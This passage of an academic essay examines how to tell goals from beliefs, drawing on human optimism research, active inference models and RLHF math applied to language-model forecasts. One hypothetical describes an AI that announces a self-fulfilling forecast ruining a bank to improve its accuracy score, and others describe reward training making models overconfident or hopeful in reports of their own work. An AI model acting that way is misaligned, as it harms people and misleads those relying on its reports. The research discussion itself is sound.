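Smith's criterion mentions only a perception that p is false, but an agent that desires p may learn that p has not happened yet, that it is impossible to attain, or that it is worse than the agent thought. The effect of this evidence on the goal also depends on whether the agent wants p for its own sake (a final goal) or as a means to something else (an instrumental goal).

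Suppose three people enter a chess tournament. Ana wants to win for its own sake. Ben wants to win because he needs the prize money for rent. Carla expects to win but doesn't care whether she does.

| News | Ana's final goal | Ben's instrumental goal | Carla's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has won yet | Persists | Persists | Hardly changes |
| The tournament is cancelled | Persists as a wish, but she stops preparing | Fades as he looks for money elsewhere | Falls to zero |
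| There is no prize money | Persists | Fades | Doesn't change |

The first row is closest to Smith's criterion, but it doesn't separate the three states. If Carla hasn't won yet, that would refute a belief that she *had* won, but it wouldn't refute a forecast that she will. So if an investigator showed a network that a wanted outcome was currently absent and the state persisted, the investigator would learn very little about whether it is a goal.

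When the tournament is cancelled, Ana's goal survives but Carla's belief fades. Ana still stops practising, because no plan can now lead to a win. The investigator could check whether she has kept the goal by reinstating the tournament and seeing whether she enters again. Ben's goal fades as Carla's belief does, so a state that gives way to this kind of evidence may still be a goal.

News about the prize distinguishes Ben from Carla because it changes the value of winning but not the chance of winning. This works only if Carla has to keep playing. If Ben had also forecast his chance of winning, his forecast would have fallen, because he will probably now withdraw. The investigator should therefore ask for a forecast that holds the player's actions fixed, as in the controllability test.

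This kind of news also helps show whether Sue wants the 49ers to win or expects them to. Suppose she learns that their next match is a friendly that doesn't count. A desire for them to win may well weaken, but a forecast that they will win should stay about the same.

Fred is a harder case because his belief has the same pattern as Ana's goal. Evidence of rain doesn't change it, and neither does learning that rain would be good or bad for his garden. Resistance to evidence therefore can't distinguish him from someone with a final goal of dry weather, so we need the half of Smith's criterion that concerns action. Suppose Fred could pay a small sum to keep the rain away. Someone who wanted dry weather and saw rain coming might pay, but Fred has no reason to, because he is sure it will stay dry.

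### Can one prediction learn what is worth wanting?

A theory with only one kind of state has trouble explaining these different responses. The philosopher Colin Klein argued in *What do predictive coders want?* that purely predictive solutions to the dark room problem either fail to fit the evidence or are computationally intractable. He later posed a dilemma about learning in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). Junker and colleagues explain the dilemma with an agent that drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water".

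To drive action, this prediction has to resist evidence. Otherwise the agent could take a long period of thirst as a sign that it doesn't drink when thirsty, and stop looking for water. But if the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it ought to revise the prediction. No single learning rate is right for both cases. If the prediction rested on 100 observations, like the first belief in the table of lever forecasts, 100 dry days would halve it. If it rested on 10,000, 100 dry days would hardly change it, but neither would 100 bouts of illness.

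The agent could follow a special rule that revises the prediction only when the water is bad. Klein argues that this rule can't be ordinary Bayesian updating, which would also count the dry days as evidence. The agent could also build exceptions into the prediction, such as "unless the water is contaminated", but it would need a practically endless list of them. An agent with separate desires can come to prefer bottled drinks to tap water without changing its other beliefs.

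Van de Cruys and colleagues use controlled optimism to explain how one kind of state can resist evidence at some times and yield to it at others. On their account, whether an agent acts or changes its mind depends on how confident it is that it can attain an outcome. Its predictions have to be optimistic enough to make it act but realistic enough to come true. They cite placebo experiments in which the strength of the effect depended on how confidently people expected relief. People who expect too much are soon disappointed, and then give their later expectations less precision.

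This account reasonably explains what happens when an outcome turns out to be unattainable. For example, cancelling a tournament destroys a player's confidence that she can attain her goal. But an agent can drink water as easily after it is contaminated as before, so its confidence that it can drink the water gives it no reason to stop.

The natural reply is that the agent also predicts that it will stay healthy, and that this deeper prediction overrides the one about drinking. This fits a proposal sometimes made about active inference agents with many layers of prediction. The deepest layers, which predict things like body temperature, hardly change and act as preferences. Layers nearer the senses change quickly and act more like beliefs, and other layers fall in between. In *Beyond desire?*, Clark similarly treats desires as predictions of various kinds and time-scales.

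Speed of change is an unreliable guide to whether a state is a goal, although many instrumental goals do change faster than the needs they serve. The agent can stop wanting water from one well and still want to be healthy. But people's belief that unsupported objects fall is about as deep and slow to change as any state they have, and it isn't a wish for things to fall. Preferences can also change in seconds, since, as Junker and colleagues point out, we often need only one bite to know whether we like a dish.

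### Preferences that learn by counting

Torresan and colleagues note that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify an agent's preferences. In most simulations, these preferences resist evidence simply because the modeller gave them no way to change. Agents that learn their own preferences are therefore a better test of whether resistance to evidence shows that a state is a goal.

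Sajid, Ball and colleagues built agents of this kind for the frozen lake. Each agent started with no preferences and learned them from a tally of the outcomes it observed. A hole traps whoever falls in, so an agent that fell in early kept observing itself in a hole and came to prefer being there. Agents that learned about the lake while learning their preferences explored at first, but after five episodes they went straight to the hole. Other agents happened to reach the frisbee repeatedly and learned to prefer reaching it.

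These agents learned from how often an outcome occurred, so no observation could show them that the hole was worse than they had thought. Junker and colleagues therefore argue that learning values needs a non-Bayesian rule, such as one that responds to how the food tastes. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026) avoids the confusion by keeping the agent's fixed preferences separate from the distribution over outcomes that it learns from observation.

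Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, extended preference learning to agents based on neural networks. They trained each agent's network to predict what would happen as the agent moved at random, then froze the network's weights. The agent then explored without reward and updated its preferences after each episode based on what it had encountered. It developed precise preferences and kept to a small area on a lake that stayed the same, but remained uncertain about its preferences and continued exploring when the researchers kept rearranging the lake.

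In that second stage, the agent's preferences changed with experience, but its general knowledge of how the lake worked could not change because the researchers had frozen it. An investigator who took the more resistant state to be the goal would classify the agent's knowledge of the lake as its goal and its preference for one corner as a belief.

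## How does human optimism fare on the two tests?

Psychologists have studied optimism in people for more than forty years, which makes it a useful case for checking the two tests. Unrealistic optimism, as they call it, is an optimistic belief about one's own future, so the tests should classify it as a belief.

Many studies use a method that the psychologist Neil Weinstein popularized in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events, such as owning a home or dropping out of college, compared with their classmates'. On average, the students rated their own chances as higher for the good events and lower for the bad ones. Any one student may have been right, but the students can't all have better chances than the group's average.

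### Optimism and control

People tend to be more optimistic about events they think they can control. *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002) confirmed this for negative events by combining 27 independent samples. The strength of the relationship depended on people's nationality, whether they were students, how much at risk they were, and how the researchers measured optimism. An earlier version of the analysis, covering 21 studies, found a correlation of 0.49, which *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* (Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, 2001) describes as a large effect. According to *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members*, later studies also suggest that people are optimistic about controllable events but judge their own and other people's chances to be similar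 for uncontrollable ones.

Under the simplest form of the controllability test, human optimism would count as a goal, because the bias seems to appear only where people have some control.

However, these studies didn't fix anyone's actions, so people's forecasts of their own futures included whatever they expected to do. A woman who believes she can protect herself from HIV, and intends to, should forecast a low risk. Her goal affects the forecast through her actions, as the controllability test allows. To get an action-fixed forecast, the researchers would have had to ask for her risk given particular precautions. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd also noted in 2001 that nobody had published an experiment on how perceived control affects the bias, so the evidence was only correlational.

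People may also overestimate how much control they have, which psychologists call the illusion of control. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, a meta-analysis of experiments on it, found a moderate to large average effect of 0.62 (95 per cent interval 0.49 to 0.75). A person with this illusion would be most optimistic about events she wrongly thinks she can influence, so her bias would follow perceived rather than real control.

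A third possibility is that people judge their precautions correctly but pay too much attention to them. In one study that Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe, researchers asked some female Marines to list their sexual encounters and the contraception they had used, and then to estimate their risk of an unplanned pregnancy. Their estimates were lower than those of Marines who hadn't made a list, and too low compared with the pregnancy rate in a similar group. The researchers thought the women had focused on the times they took precautions.

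### How much of the optimism is real?

The Marines study compared people's forecasts with an actual rate, but most studies only compare people's views of themselves with their views of others, which doesn't measure a tilt. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd report that when researchers can compare estimates with objective risks, the bias seems to come more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating one's own.

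The comparison can also make unbiased people look optimistic. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate this with imaginary people who know for certain whether they will get lung cancer. About 6 per cent of people in the UK get it. On the usual scale, which runs from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), those 6 per cent would choose +3. The other 94 per cent might choose −1. The average is

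0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would interpret this as optimism, even though everyone has answered correctly. The scale doesn't go high enough for the few people with bad news to balance the many with good news.

The same thing happens with any rare event. If the event is good, such as marrying a millionaire, most people will correctly say that they are less likely than average to experience it, so the group will look pessimistic. Most of Weinstein's good events were fairly common, so they didn't reveal this problem.

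Harris and colleagues repeated Weinstein's study with 102 female students, 40 events and some rarer good events. The students rated themselves less likely than average to experience the bad events, by 0.32 points on a scale from −5 to +5, but also less likely to experience the good ones, by 0.46 points. They were "optimistic" about getting AIDS, which they thought would happen to 3 per cent of their fellow students, and "pessimistic" about being injured in a road accident, which they put at 27 per cent.

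The students' estimates of how common an event was explained 58 per cent of the variation in their ratings. Controllability explained another 6 per cent. Desirability explained nothing by itself, but its combination with control added 4 per cent. We would expect this even without bias if people use their control to pursue good events and avoid bad ones. None of the five studies in the paper found optimism once the researchers had dealt with the statistical problems. The comparison method therefore provides little evidence of an optimistic bias, though this doesn't prove that people are unbiased.

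### Outcomes that people can't change

Some studies have looked at outcomes that people have little or no control over. In *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, more than 8,600 people compared their own risks from COVID-19 with other people's. They thought they had a fair amount of control over whether they became infected, but little or none over how ill they would get. Their optimism averaged 0.80 standard deviations for infection and 0.35 for severity, and the difference in perceived control explained only a small part of this gap. So people were still somewhat optimistic where they felt they had almost no control, although the problem with rare events could have contributed.

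People can also be pessimistic about things they mostly can't control. Participants in *The bright side of pessimism* thought their personal risks were below average, but those who judged their country's risks thought they were above average compared with similar countries. Participants also felt less control over their country's future than over their own. A tendency to expect good outcomes everywhere would not produce this pattern.

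A 1998 experiment by Taylor and Shepperd, which Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd also describe, is closer to a proper controllability test. The researchers told students they would be tested for an enzyme deficiency. They told some that the deficiency had severe consequences and others that it did not. Nothing a student did could change the result, as with the sealed envelope in the lever example. Most students thought they were less likely than the average student to test positive. But those who had been told of severe consequences rated their risk as average when they learned that they would get their results within moments.

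Here the value of an outcome changed people's forecasts even though they had no way to act on a goal, so the forecasts would fail the controllability test. But unlike in wishful thinking, people thought a worse outcome was *more* likely. Anxiety accounted for the whole effect. An investigator who looked only for shifts towards good outcomes would have missed it.

*Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* reports a clearer example of optimism. People learned how often abstract shapes came before a reward, and those who scored higher on a questionnaire about general optimism overestimated the probability of reward after an uncertain shape. The bias affected forecasts of rewards but not of losses, and it disappeared as people became less uncertain. Both tests would correctly classify this bias as an optimistic belief, because it distorted forecasts of events that people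 only watched and because evidence corrected it.

### Good news and bad news

Other kinds of optimism may be more persistent. In 2011, Sharot, Korn and Dolan reported that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Researchers have since used their belief-updating task in many studies. It works as follows:

1. The researchers name an event, such as card fraud, and the participant estimates how likely it is to happen to her.
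2. In many versions, she also estimates how often it happens to people in general.
3. The researchers show her the actual rate, or base rate, for people like her.
4. Later, she estimates her own chance again.

When the event is bad, the researchers count a base rate below her first estimate as good news and one above it as bad news. The update is the distance her estimate moves towards the base rate. For example, an optimist might lower her estimate from 40 to 32 per cent after seeing a base rate of 30, but raise another estimate only from 20 to 23 per cent after seeing the same figure. Her updates would be 8 points for good news and 3 for bad.

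Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that statistical artefacts could produce this asymmetry in people with no bias. For example, a woman might correctly believe that her odds of getting each of three illnesses are half the average. The base rate of each is 30 per cent, but she initially guesses that the rates are 50, 40 and 20 per cent. Once she learns the true rate, she should put her own risk at 17.6 per cent for all three.

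| Her guess at the base rate | Her own risk, before | Her own risk, after | How the task counts the news | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 17.6% | Good | 15.7 |
| 40% | 25.0% | 17.6% | Bad | −7.4 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 17.6% | Bad | 6.5 |

She seems to respond strongly to good news and, on average, not at all to bad news, although she has reasoned perfectly. This misleading result comes mostly from the second illness, which she learned was rarer than she had thought. The task counts this as bad news because the base rate was still higher than her estimate of her own risk.

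Researchers can avoid the mistake by classifying the news according to her guess at the base rate. They can also calculate how far her estimate of her own risk should have moved and compare this with how far it did. In log-odds, it should move exactly as far as her estimate of the base rate, and it does for all three illnesses.

*How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) had already compared different definitions of good news. It found that prior beliefs could explain the asymmetry in people's estimates of risks to the population, but that the asymmetry in estimates of their own risk remained. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017), a reply to Shah and colleagues, reported the asymmetry for both good and bad events. It also found that people's updates were closer to what Bayes' rule requires after good news than after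 bad.

In 2022, Burton and colleagues raised a different objection. They reported that people update asymmetrically even about neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent, revising their estimates more when an event turns out to be less likely than they thought. If so, people's larger updates after learning that cancer is rarer than they thought might have nothing to do with wanting to avoid it. But this would not easily explain the results for good events, where the good news is that an event is *more* likely.

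Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed the data from Burton and colleagues' four experiments. On three of four measures, the asymmetry appeared in the first experiment but not in the others. On the fourth, it was clear when they combined all 500 participants, so the results are more mixed than the title suggests. Garrett and Sharot also ran a new experiment with 100 people and found no asymmetry for events that each person had rated as neutral. They did not preregister their plans, and they were defending their own earlier findings. The dispute leaves doubt about how large the human bias is, even if some of it survives the corrections.

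### Optimism outside the preferences

An active inference model can represent optimism without using the preference prior. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy, 2025) places optimism in the likelihood, which is table A in the maze example. The agent can be in an optimistic or a pessimistic state. In the optimistic state, its likelihood is more precise for good outcomes, so it expects them more and learns more from them. An optimism level of 0.8 means the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to being in the optimistic state.

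Fisher and colleagues first simulated how children might lose their optimism. They gave 200 agents an initial optimism of 0.8 and exposed them to good and bad events over five simulated years. The agents couldn't act and had no preferences. Those that experienced more bad events generally became less optimistic. One agent ended at 0.07 after 98 per cent of its events were bad, while another ended at 0.86 after 56 per cent of its events were good. The relationship wasn't exact, partly because early events had more influence than later ones.

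In the second simulation, agents did the belief-updating task. More optimistic agents updated their beliefs more after good news, and pessimistic ones updated more after bad news. Agents at 0.9 resembled 14 healthy people in an earlier study, while those at 0.5 resembled 15 patients with depression. But the researchers had tried different values for the likelihood to see which best reproduced the published findings, so the resemblance is not independent evidence for the model.

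The third simulation let agents choose between a risky arm that could win or lose $4, a safer arm that could win or lose $1, and not playing. All the agents had the same preferences. The agent with an optimism level of 0.7 won the most over 60 trials because it kept choosing the risky arm, which paid best overall. The most optimistic agents did worse. The agent at 0.1 stopped playing after some early losses because it didn't expect to win, though an observer might have thought it didn't care about money.

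This model should fail the controllability test, as an optimistic belief should. If an investigator chose the arm for an optimistic agent, the agent would still expect to win more often than it does. The update-resistance test would give different results in different simulations. In the first, bad events slowly reduce the agent's optimism. In the second, the researchers fixed the optimism for the whole task, so no amount of bad news would change it. The agent's estimate of a particular risk would still change during that time, so the investigator has to decide whether to test that estimate or the general optimism behind it. Testing the general optimism requires a much longer period.

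The model also shows a weakness in one check suggested for the controllability test, which is to change an outcome's value and see whether the forecast changes. If the investigator reversed the payoffs so that every "win" cost the agent money, the agent's preferences would change but its likelihood would not, so it would still expect too many "wins". The investigator would conclude that the error had nothing to do with value and would subtract all of it from the tilt.

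In contrast, *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) proposes a model in which a change in value immediately changes a belief. A person unconsciously works out the probability of each hypothesis using Bayes' rule, then consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest expected value. In Rigoli's example, the evidence gives climate change a probability of 0.2. Accepting climate change is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 3.6. If accepting that it is a hoax is worth 2, the person believes in climate change. If accepting climate change when it is true were worth nothing, its expected value would fall to 1.6, and the person would believe in the hoax on the same evidence.

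Changing the stakes would detect Rigoli's kind of optimism but not Fisher and colleagues'. To detect both, an investigator should also compare the agent's errors across many unrelated outcomes that it already regards as good or bad. If the errors consistently favour the good ones, the agent is probably optimistic, even if changing the value of a single outcome has no immediate effect.

### Biases that the tests could miss

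Asking for action-fixed forecasts would avoid classifying people's optimism as a goal just because it varies with how much control they have. But it could hide optimism about their own actions. Suppose a man correctly believes that his risk of heart disease is 10 per cent if he exercises and 30 per cent if he doesn't. He thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he will exercise, so he puts his overall risk at 12 per cent. In fact, only half the people like him exercise, so the evidence supports 20 per cent.

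His overall forecast has a tilt of 0.61 towards staying healthy, but both of his action-fixed forecasts are correct, so the bias is in his forecast of his own behaviour. An investigator should therefore also ask an agent what it expects to do and compare the answer with what it does.

The asymmetry between good and bad news creates a problem for the update-resistance test. Suppose someone repeatedly sees an event that is good with probability p. After each good result, she moves her forecast a fraction g of the way towards 1, and after each bad result, a fraction b of the way towards 0. Her forecast f settles around the point where these movements balance:

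p × g × (1 − f) = (1 − p) × b × f

Rearranging gives

f/(1 − f) = (g/b) × p/(1 − p)

Her long-run tilt is therefore ln(g/b). If she learns twice as quickly from good results, it is 0.69, however many results she sees. With p at 0.5, her forecast settles around 0.667. Nobody has shown that people behave this way over long periods, since the belief-updating task usually gives them a single statistic about each event. But if they do, an investigator who expected an optimistic bias to disappear as data arrived would mistake this bias for a goal.

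The investigator could avoid this by changing how often the event is good. If p falls to 0.1, the optimist's forecast will fall to about 0.18, which is still too high but much lower than before. A fixed preference would stay at 0.667.

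## What can a language model influence by what it writes?

To run the controllability test on a person, an investigator sets the person's action and asks what they expect to happen. This is harder with a language model, because its predictions and actions take the same form. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities are a forecast when someone else wrote the text, but they are the model's policy when the model is writing, because a program then draws the next token from them.

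A model working as an agent alternates between writing commands and reading the results the computer prints. Suppose it gives the word "passed" a probability of 0.6. That number is a forecast if a testing program is about to print the next word, but it is the model's own tendency to say "passed" if the model is about to report on its work.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that there is no strong distinction between action and communication for models in ordinary conversation. If a man tells others the ice is safe but walks round the pond himself, we can tell he doesn't believe it. If a chatbot calls the ice safe in one conversation and unsafe in another, we have only its two statements, and it isn't obvious which, if either, it believes. An agent that runs commands has more chances to act against its words, but its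 beliefs are still hard to infer from its actions. We can usually work out an animal's beliefs from what it does because we can guess what it wants, but with a language model we are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs.

### How rewards tilt a predictor

Post-training makes the problem worse, because it turns forecasts into preferences by a simple formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive it for the usual method of training with human feedback. Developers start with a model that gives each text x a probability p0(x). A second network, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of texts, gives each text a reward r(x). Training then looks for a new distribution p that maximises

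average reward − β × KL(p, p0)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. Without the penalty, the best solution would be to write only the highest-scoring text, however narrow its lead.

To find the best solution with the penalty, we can write both terms as one sum over texts:

Σ p(x) × [r(x) − β log(p(x)/p0(x))]

The reward r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), so we can move it inside the logarithm:

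−β Σ p(x) log[p(x) / (p0(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The quantities p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) don't add up to 1, so we divide them by their total, Z, and call the result p*(x). The objective is then

β log Z − β × KL(p, p*)

Training can't change the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative, and is zero only when p and p* are the same. The best distribution is therefore

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

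Suppose a model has to turn down a job applicant and originally writes a blunt letter with probability 0.8 and a tactful one with probability 0.2. The tactful letter earns a reward of 1 and the blunt one earns 0. The model will write the tactful letter 40 per cent of the time with β at 1, and 93 per cent of the time with β at 0.25. The log-odds of the tactful letter rise by the difference in reward divided by β, which is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

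If the original model had assigned every text the same probability, p* would be proportional to exp(r/β), which is the formula for a preference prior. But p* also reflects what the original model had learned about which texts are common. Korbak and colleagues describe training as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence, and they trace the idea to control as inference.

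An investigator who has a model from both before and after training can separate its values from its beliefs, because β log(p*/p0) equals the reward minus a constant. Nobody can do this for a person, whose values and beliefs developed together. But real training only approximates this formula. A network may be unable to represent p* exactly, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the training early.

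### Where the tilt may fall

If a model writes the whole text, the tilt doesn't make any forecast wrong. The model will write the tactful letter 93 per cent of the time, so 0.93 is an accurate prediction of its own behaviour. The tilt can make forecasts wrong when something else writes part of the text.

Suppose a model calls a tool, such as a program that books a flight, and the call succeeds with probability 0.6. A successful transcript has a weight of 3 and a failed one a weight of 1. If we apply the formula to the whole transcript, including the tool's reply, the predicted probability of success becomes

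(0.6 × 3) / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.818

This tilt of 1.10 in log-odds is a mistake, because the tool will still succeed 60 per cent of the time. If the tilt applies only to the model's own words, the forecast after the call stays at 0.6.

The model can still improve its chance of success by what it writes, for instance by learning to call a more reliable tool. Its overall forecast of success may then rise, as long as its forecast for each tool stays the same, like the frozen dynamics in Levine's work.

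*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves Korbak and colleagues' result for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through. The proof assumes that the trained distribution can match p* exactly. That assumption fails when a tool with random results produces some of those states, because nothing the agent writes can improve the odds of a good result.

A careless training method could still teach the model to overestimate its chance of success. If developers counted each successful transcript three times and trained the model to predict every word, it would learn to forecast a 0.818 probability of success.

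### Why leaving out the tool's words is not enough

Developers usually avoid this by excluding the tool's words from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. To keep training stable, they computed the loss only on words the model had written and left the retrieved passages out of the drift penalty too. Rewards therefore don't directly raise the probability the model assigns to a lucky search result, but nothing prevents that probability from changing. The same weights produce the model's queries and its predictions of the results, so training one can change the other.

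*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of this kind in models that learned to imitate 50,000 recorded sessions at a computer terminal. Models trained only on the recorded commands became worse than the original model at predicting most of the terminal's output. At the start of training, the adjustments that would improve command writing and output prediction pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Within 10 to 20 training steps they were unrelated, so practice at writing commands no longer helped the model predict their results. Including the terminal's output in the loss prevented the decline.

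*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for training by reward. The models were tested on 2,168 sessions that a stronger model had produced. Ordinary reward training on commands alone barely changed how well the models predicted the terminal's output, even though they completed more tasks. The damage may come more from imitation than from rewards, although Zhang and colleagues' imitation training also used a learning rate ten times higher.

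Neither result shows whether the forecasts lean towards good outcomes. Both papers measure cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the words that actually appeared. For a tool that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the correct forecast scores 0.67. An optimistic forecast of 0.818 scores 0.80, and an equally tilted pessimistic forecast of 0.333 scores 0.82. Either error raises the score, so the score doesn't show which one the model is making. A tilt can also be nearly undetectable. If only one word in a hundred of the tool's reply depends on whether the call succeeded, the optimistic forecast raises the average by about 0.001.

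Good performance doesn't show that the forecasts are sound. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, using household tasks in a text-based simulator. They asked a model to predict the result of each action and rewarded it when its prediction resembled the real result. They rewarded a second copy when its prediction resembled a result from a different moment, and they rewarded a third copy at random.

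| Reward for predictions | Correct predictions | Successful attempts at tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| Resembling the real result | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Resembling a wrong result | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Random | 52.8% | 30.4% |

The copy trained on wrong results predicted much less accurately than the untrained model but completed three times as many tasks. Che and colleagues found that the trained copies compared more possible actions and spent less time going in circles, neither of which requires accurate predictions.

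A model could become overconfident even if the way it predicts a tool's reply from the preceding words doesn't change. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes language models as unusual active inference agents and notes that a model's output becomes part of its input without being marked as its own. The paper compares this to delusions of control, in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. The brain normally avoids this confusion by sending a copy of each motor command to the senses. Ortega and colleagues mention that this may be why we can't tickle ourselves.

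Suppose human programmers write "this should fix it" after half of their repairs, and those repairs pass their tests 80 per cent of the time. The other half pass 50 per cent of the time. A model learns these figures from the programmers' transcripts. Reward training then teaches it to write the sentence after every repair, because people like confident assistants, but doesn't change the repairs, which still pass 65 per cent of the time. If the model reads its own sentence as it would read a programmer's, it will forecast an 80 per cent chance of passing, which is too high by 0.77 in log-odds.

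Modern systems often put markers around a tool's output or a user's message, which give a model the information it needs to tell its own words from others'. To check whether the model uses this information, an investigator could delete the confident sentence and see whether the forecast falls. Training the model to predict the tests' results in its own sessions should also correct the error, because those sessions would include many confident repairs that fail. Shrivastava and colleagues' method does this for terminal output, and it reduced their largest model's cross-entropy on one set of sessions from 0.24 to 0.07. Zhang and colleagues' method uses an expert's sessions instead, so it wouldn't show the model how often its own confidence is misplaced. If developers kept only the expert's successful sessions, the model could even learn to expect too much success.

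An investigator should record both the forecast a model states and the probability the network gives to the tool's actual reply, because the two could differ. If a user asks whether a booking will go through and the model answers "80 per cent", rewards act directly on that answer because the model wrote it. People might give higher scores to hopeful answers, which could raise the stated forecast to 80 per cent while the probability the network gives to the tool's actual reply stays at 60 per cent.

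### What post-trained models lose as predictors

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well post-trained models still predict text they didn't write. It compared Llama 2 and OLMo models with versions trained on human feedback, using nine collections of text that included web pages, news and conversations with assistants. The post-trained versions predicted worse throughout, even on the kind of conversation they had been trained for.

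We would expect some of this from the formula for p*. A model that has learned to write tactful letters 93 per cent of the time will assign low probability to the blunt letters people send if it applies the same probabilities when it reads, even if it has lost no knowledge of people. Li and colleagues therefore trained both versions further on text from each collection to see whether the post-trained ones would catch up. They remained worse, which suggests that the change goes deeper than a tilt in the final probabilities, though the researchers don't regard the question as settled.

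On text they had written themselves, the post-trained models gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original models. On human text, they were slightly less certain than the originals. Their confidence about their own text is not a bias, because their own predictions determine what it will contain. When Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 questions, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 per cent of a model's answers on average. The researchers suggest that such phrases act as an outline, which lets the model write a long answer that stays coherent.

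They also argue that a model of fixed size must make some trade-off between acting as an agent and predicting text. An agent has to make its own future predictable in order to plan, while a predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in other people's text. But a model could in principle be predictable in its own turns and uncertain about everyone else's, so the argument depends on how much of the network the two tasks have to share.

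Newer work confirms the loss but suggests it may be avoidable. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on the choices of more than 200,000 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models nearly always predicted people's responses less well than the original models did. The effect was small but growing. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the original models kept improving. But a model that the researchers trained specifically on human choices predicted people better in new experiments. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) likewise reports a form of post-training that matched or improved on the original model's fit to a range of answers in 20 of 21 comparisons.

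Rewards aren't the only cause of this loss of accuracy. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce random answers with stated probabilities. In all three model families tested, the post-trained versions did this worse than the originals. The developers of one family describe its post-training as imitation without human-feedback rewards. A model can lose accuracy in any direction, so these studies don't show whether post-trained models expect too many good outcomes.

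### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far, the model has had no control over the tool's reply after making the call. Other outcomes depend on what the model predicts. Kulveit and colleagues list several ways a model's predictions affect the world: people carry out plans it suggests, other software acts on its output, and its text changes how readers think. They therefore count every token in a conversation as a small action.

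Suppose a widely read model forecasts whether a bank will survive the month. If nobody sees the forecast, the bank has a 0.6 chance. If the model publishes 0.9, depositors relax and the chance rises to 0.9. If it publishes 0.02, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance falls to 0.02. Both forecasts are accurate. An investigator who compared the 0.9 forecast with the original 0.6 chance would find a tilt of 1.79 and might call it optimism, but the difference is the real effect of publishing the forecast.

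More than one forecast would be accurate if announced, so the model's goals can determine which one it announces. A model whose goal is the bank's survival would announce a 0.9 chance of survival, without holding any false belief. A model whose only goal is a good accuracy score would do better to announce 0.02, because near-certain events are easier to predict. Its average cross-entropy penalty would be 0.10 instead of 0.33. This second model isn't optimistic, but it would ruin the bank to make its prediction come true.

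Ordinary training on existing text doesn't reward a model for influencing what it predicts, because that text is already written. Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentive to appear as developers train models on the results of the models' own output. In 2023 they thought this loop was still slow, since a new generation of models appeared only about once a year, but they predicted that commercial pressure would speed it up.

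To separate influence from bias, the investigator can ask for a forecast that no depositor will see, and make sure the model knows this. Both models should then answer 0.6, and one that still answers 0.9 is biased. When the model calls a tool, the investigator doesn't need to ask for a forecast. She can fix the transcript up to the end of the call and read off the probability the network gives to each possible reply. The model never writes this forecast down, so the forecast can't affect what the tool does.

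## Do language models overestimate good outcomes?

Most researchers who study optimism in language models ask a model for a probability and record its answer. They rarely measure the probability the network assigns to a tool's reply, so their results concern stated forecasts. Models turn out to be badly overconfident about their own work, but there is much less evidence that they overestimate the chance of good outcomes in general.

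### Events the model can't influence

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) contains 60 short scenarios about ordinary uncertain events. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. In others, a shop considers selling online or someone starts exercising after work. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the student passes and, separately, for the probability that the student does not. The model can't help the student, so a goal should not affect either answer.

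They tested 16 models from eight developers and scored each pair of answers, in percentage points, as

score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

A positive score counts as optimism. Fourteen models had positive averages, between +4.2 and +16.6. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages. When a scenario stated the relevant rate, such as a 25 per cent chance of admission, every model repeated it and scored zero.

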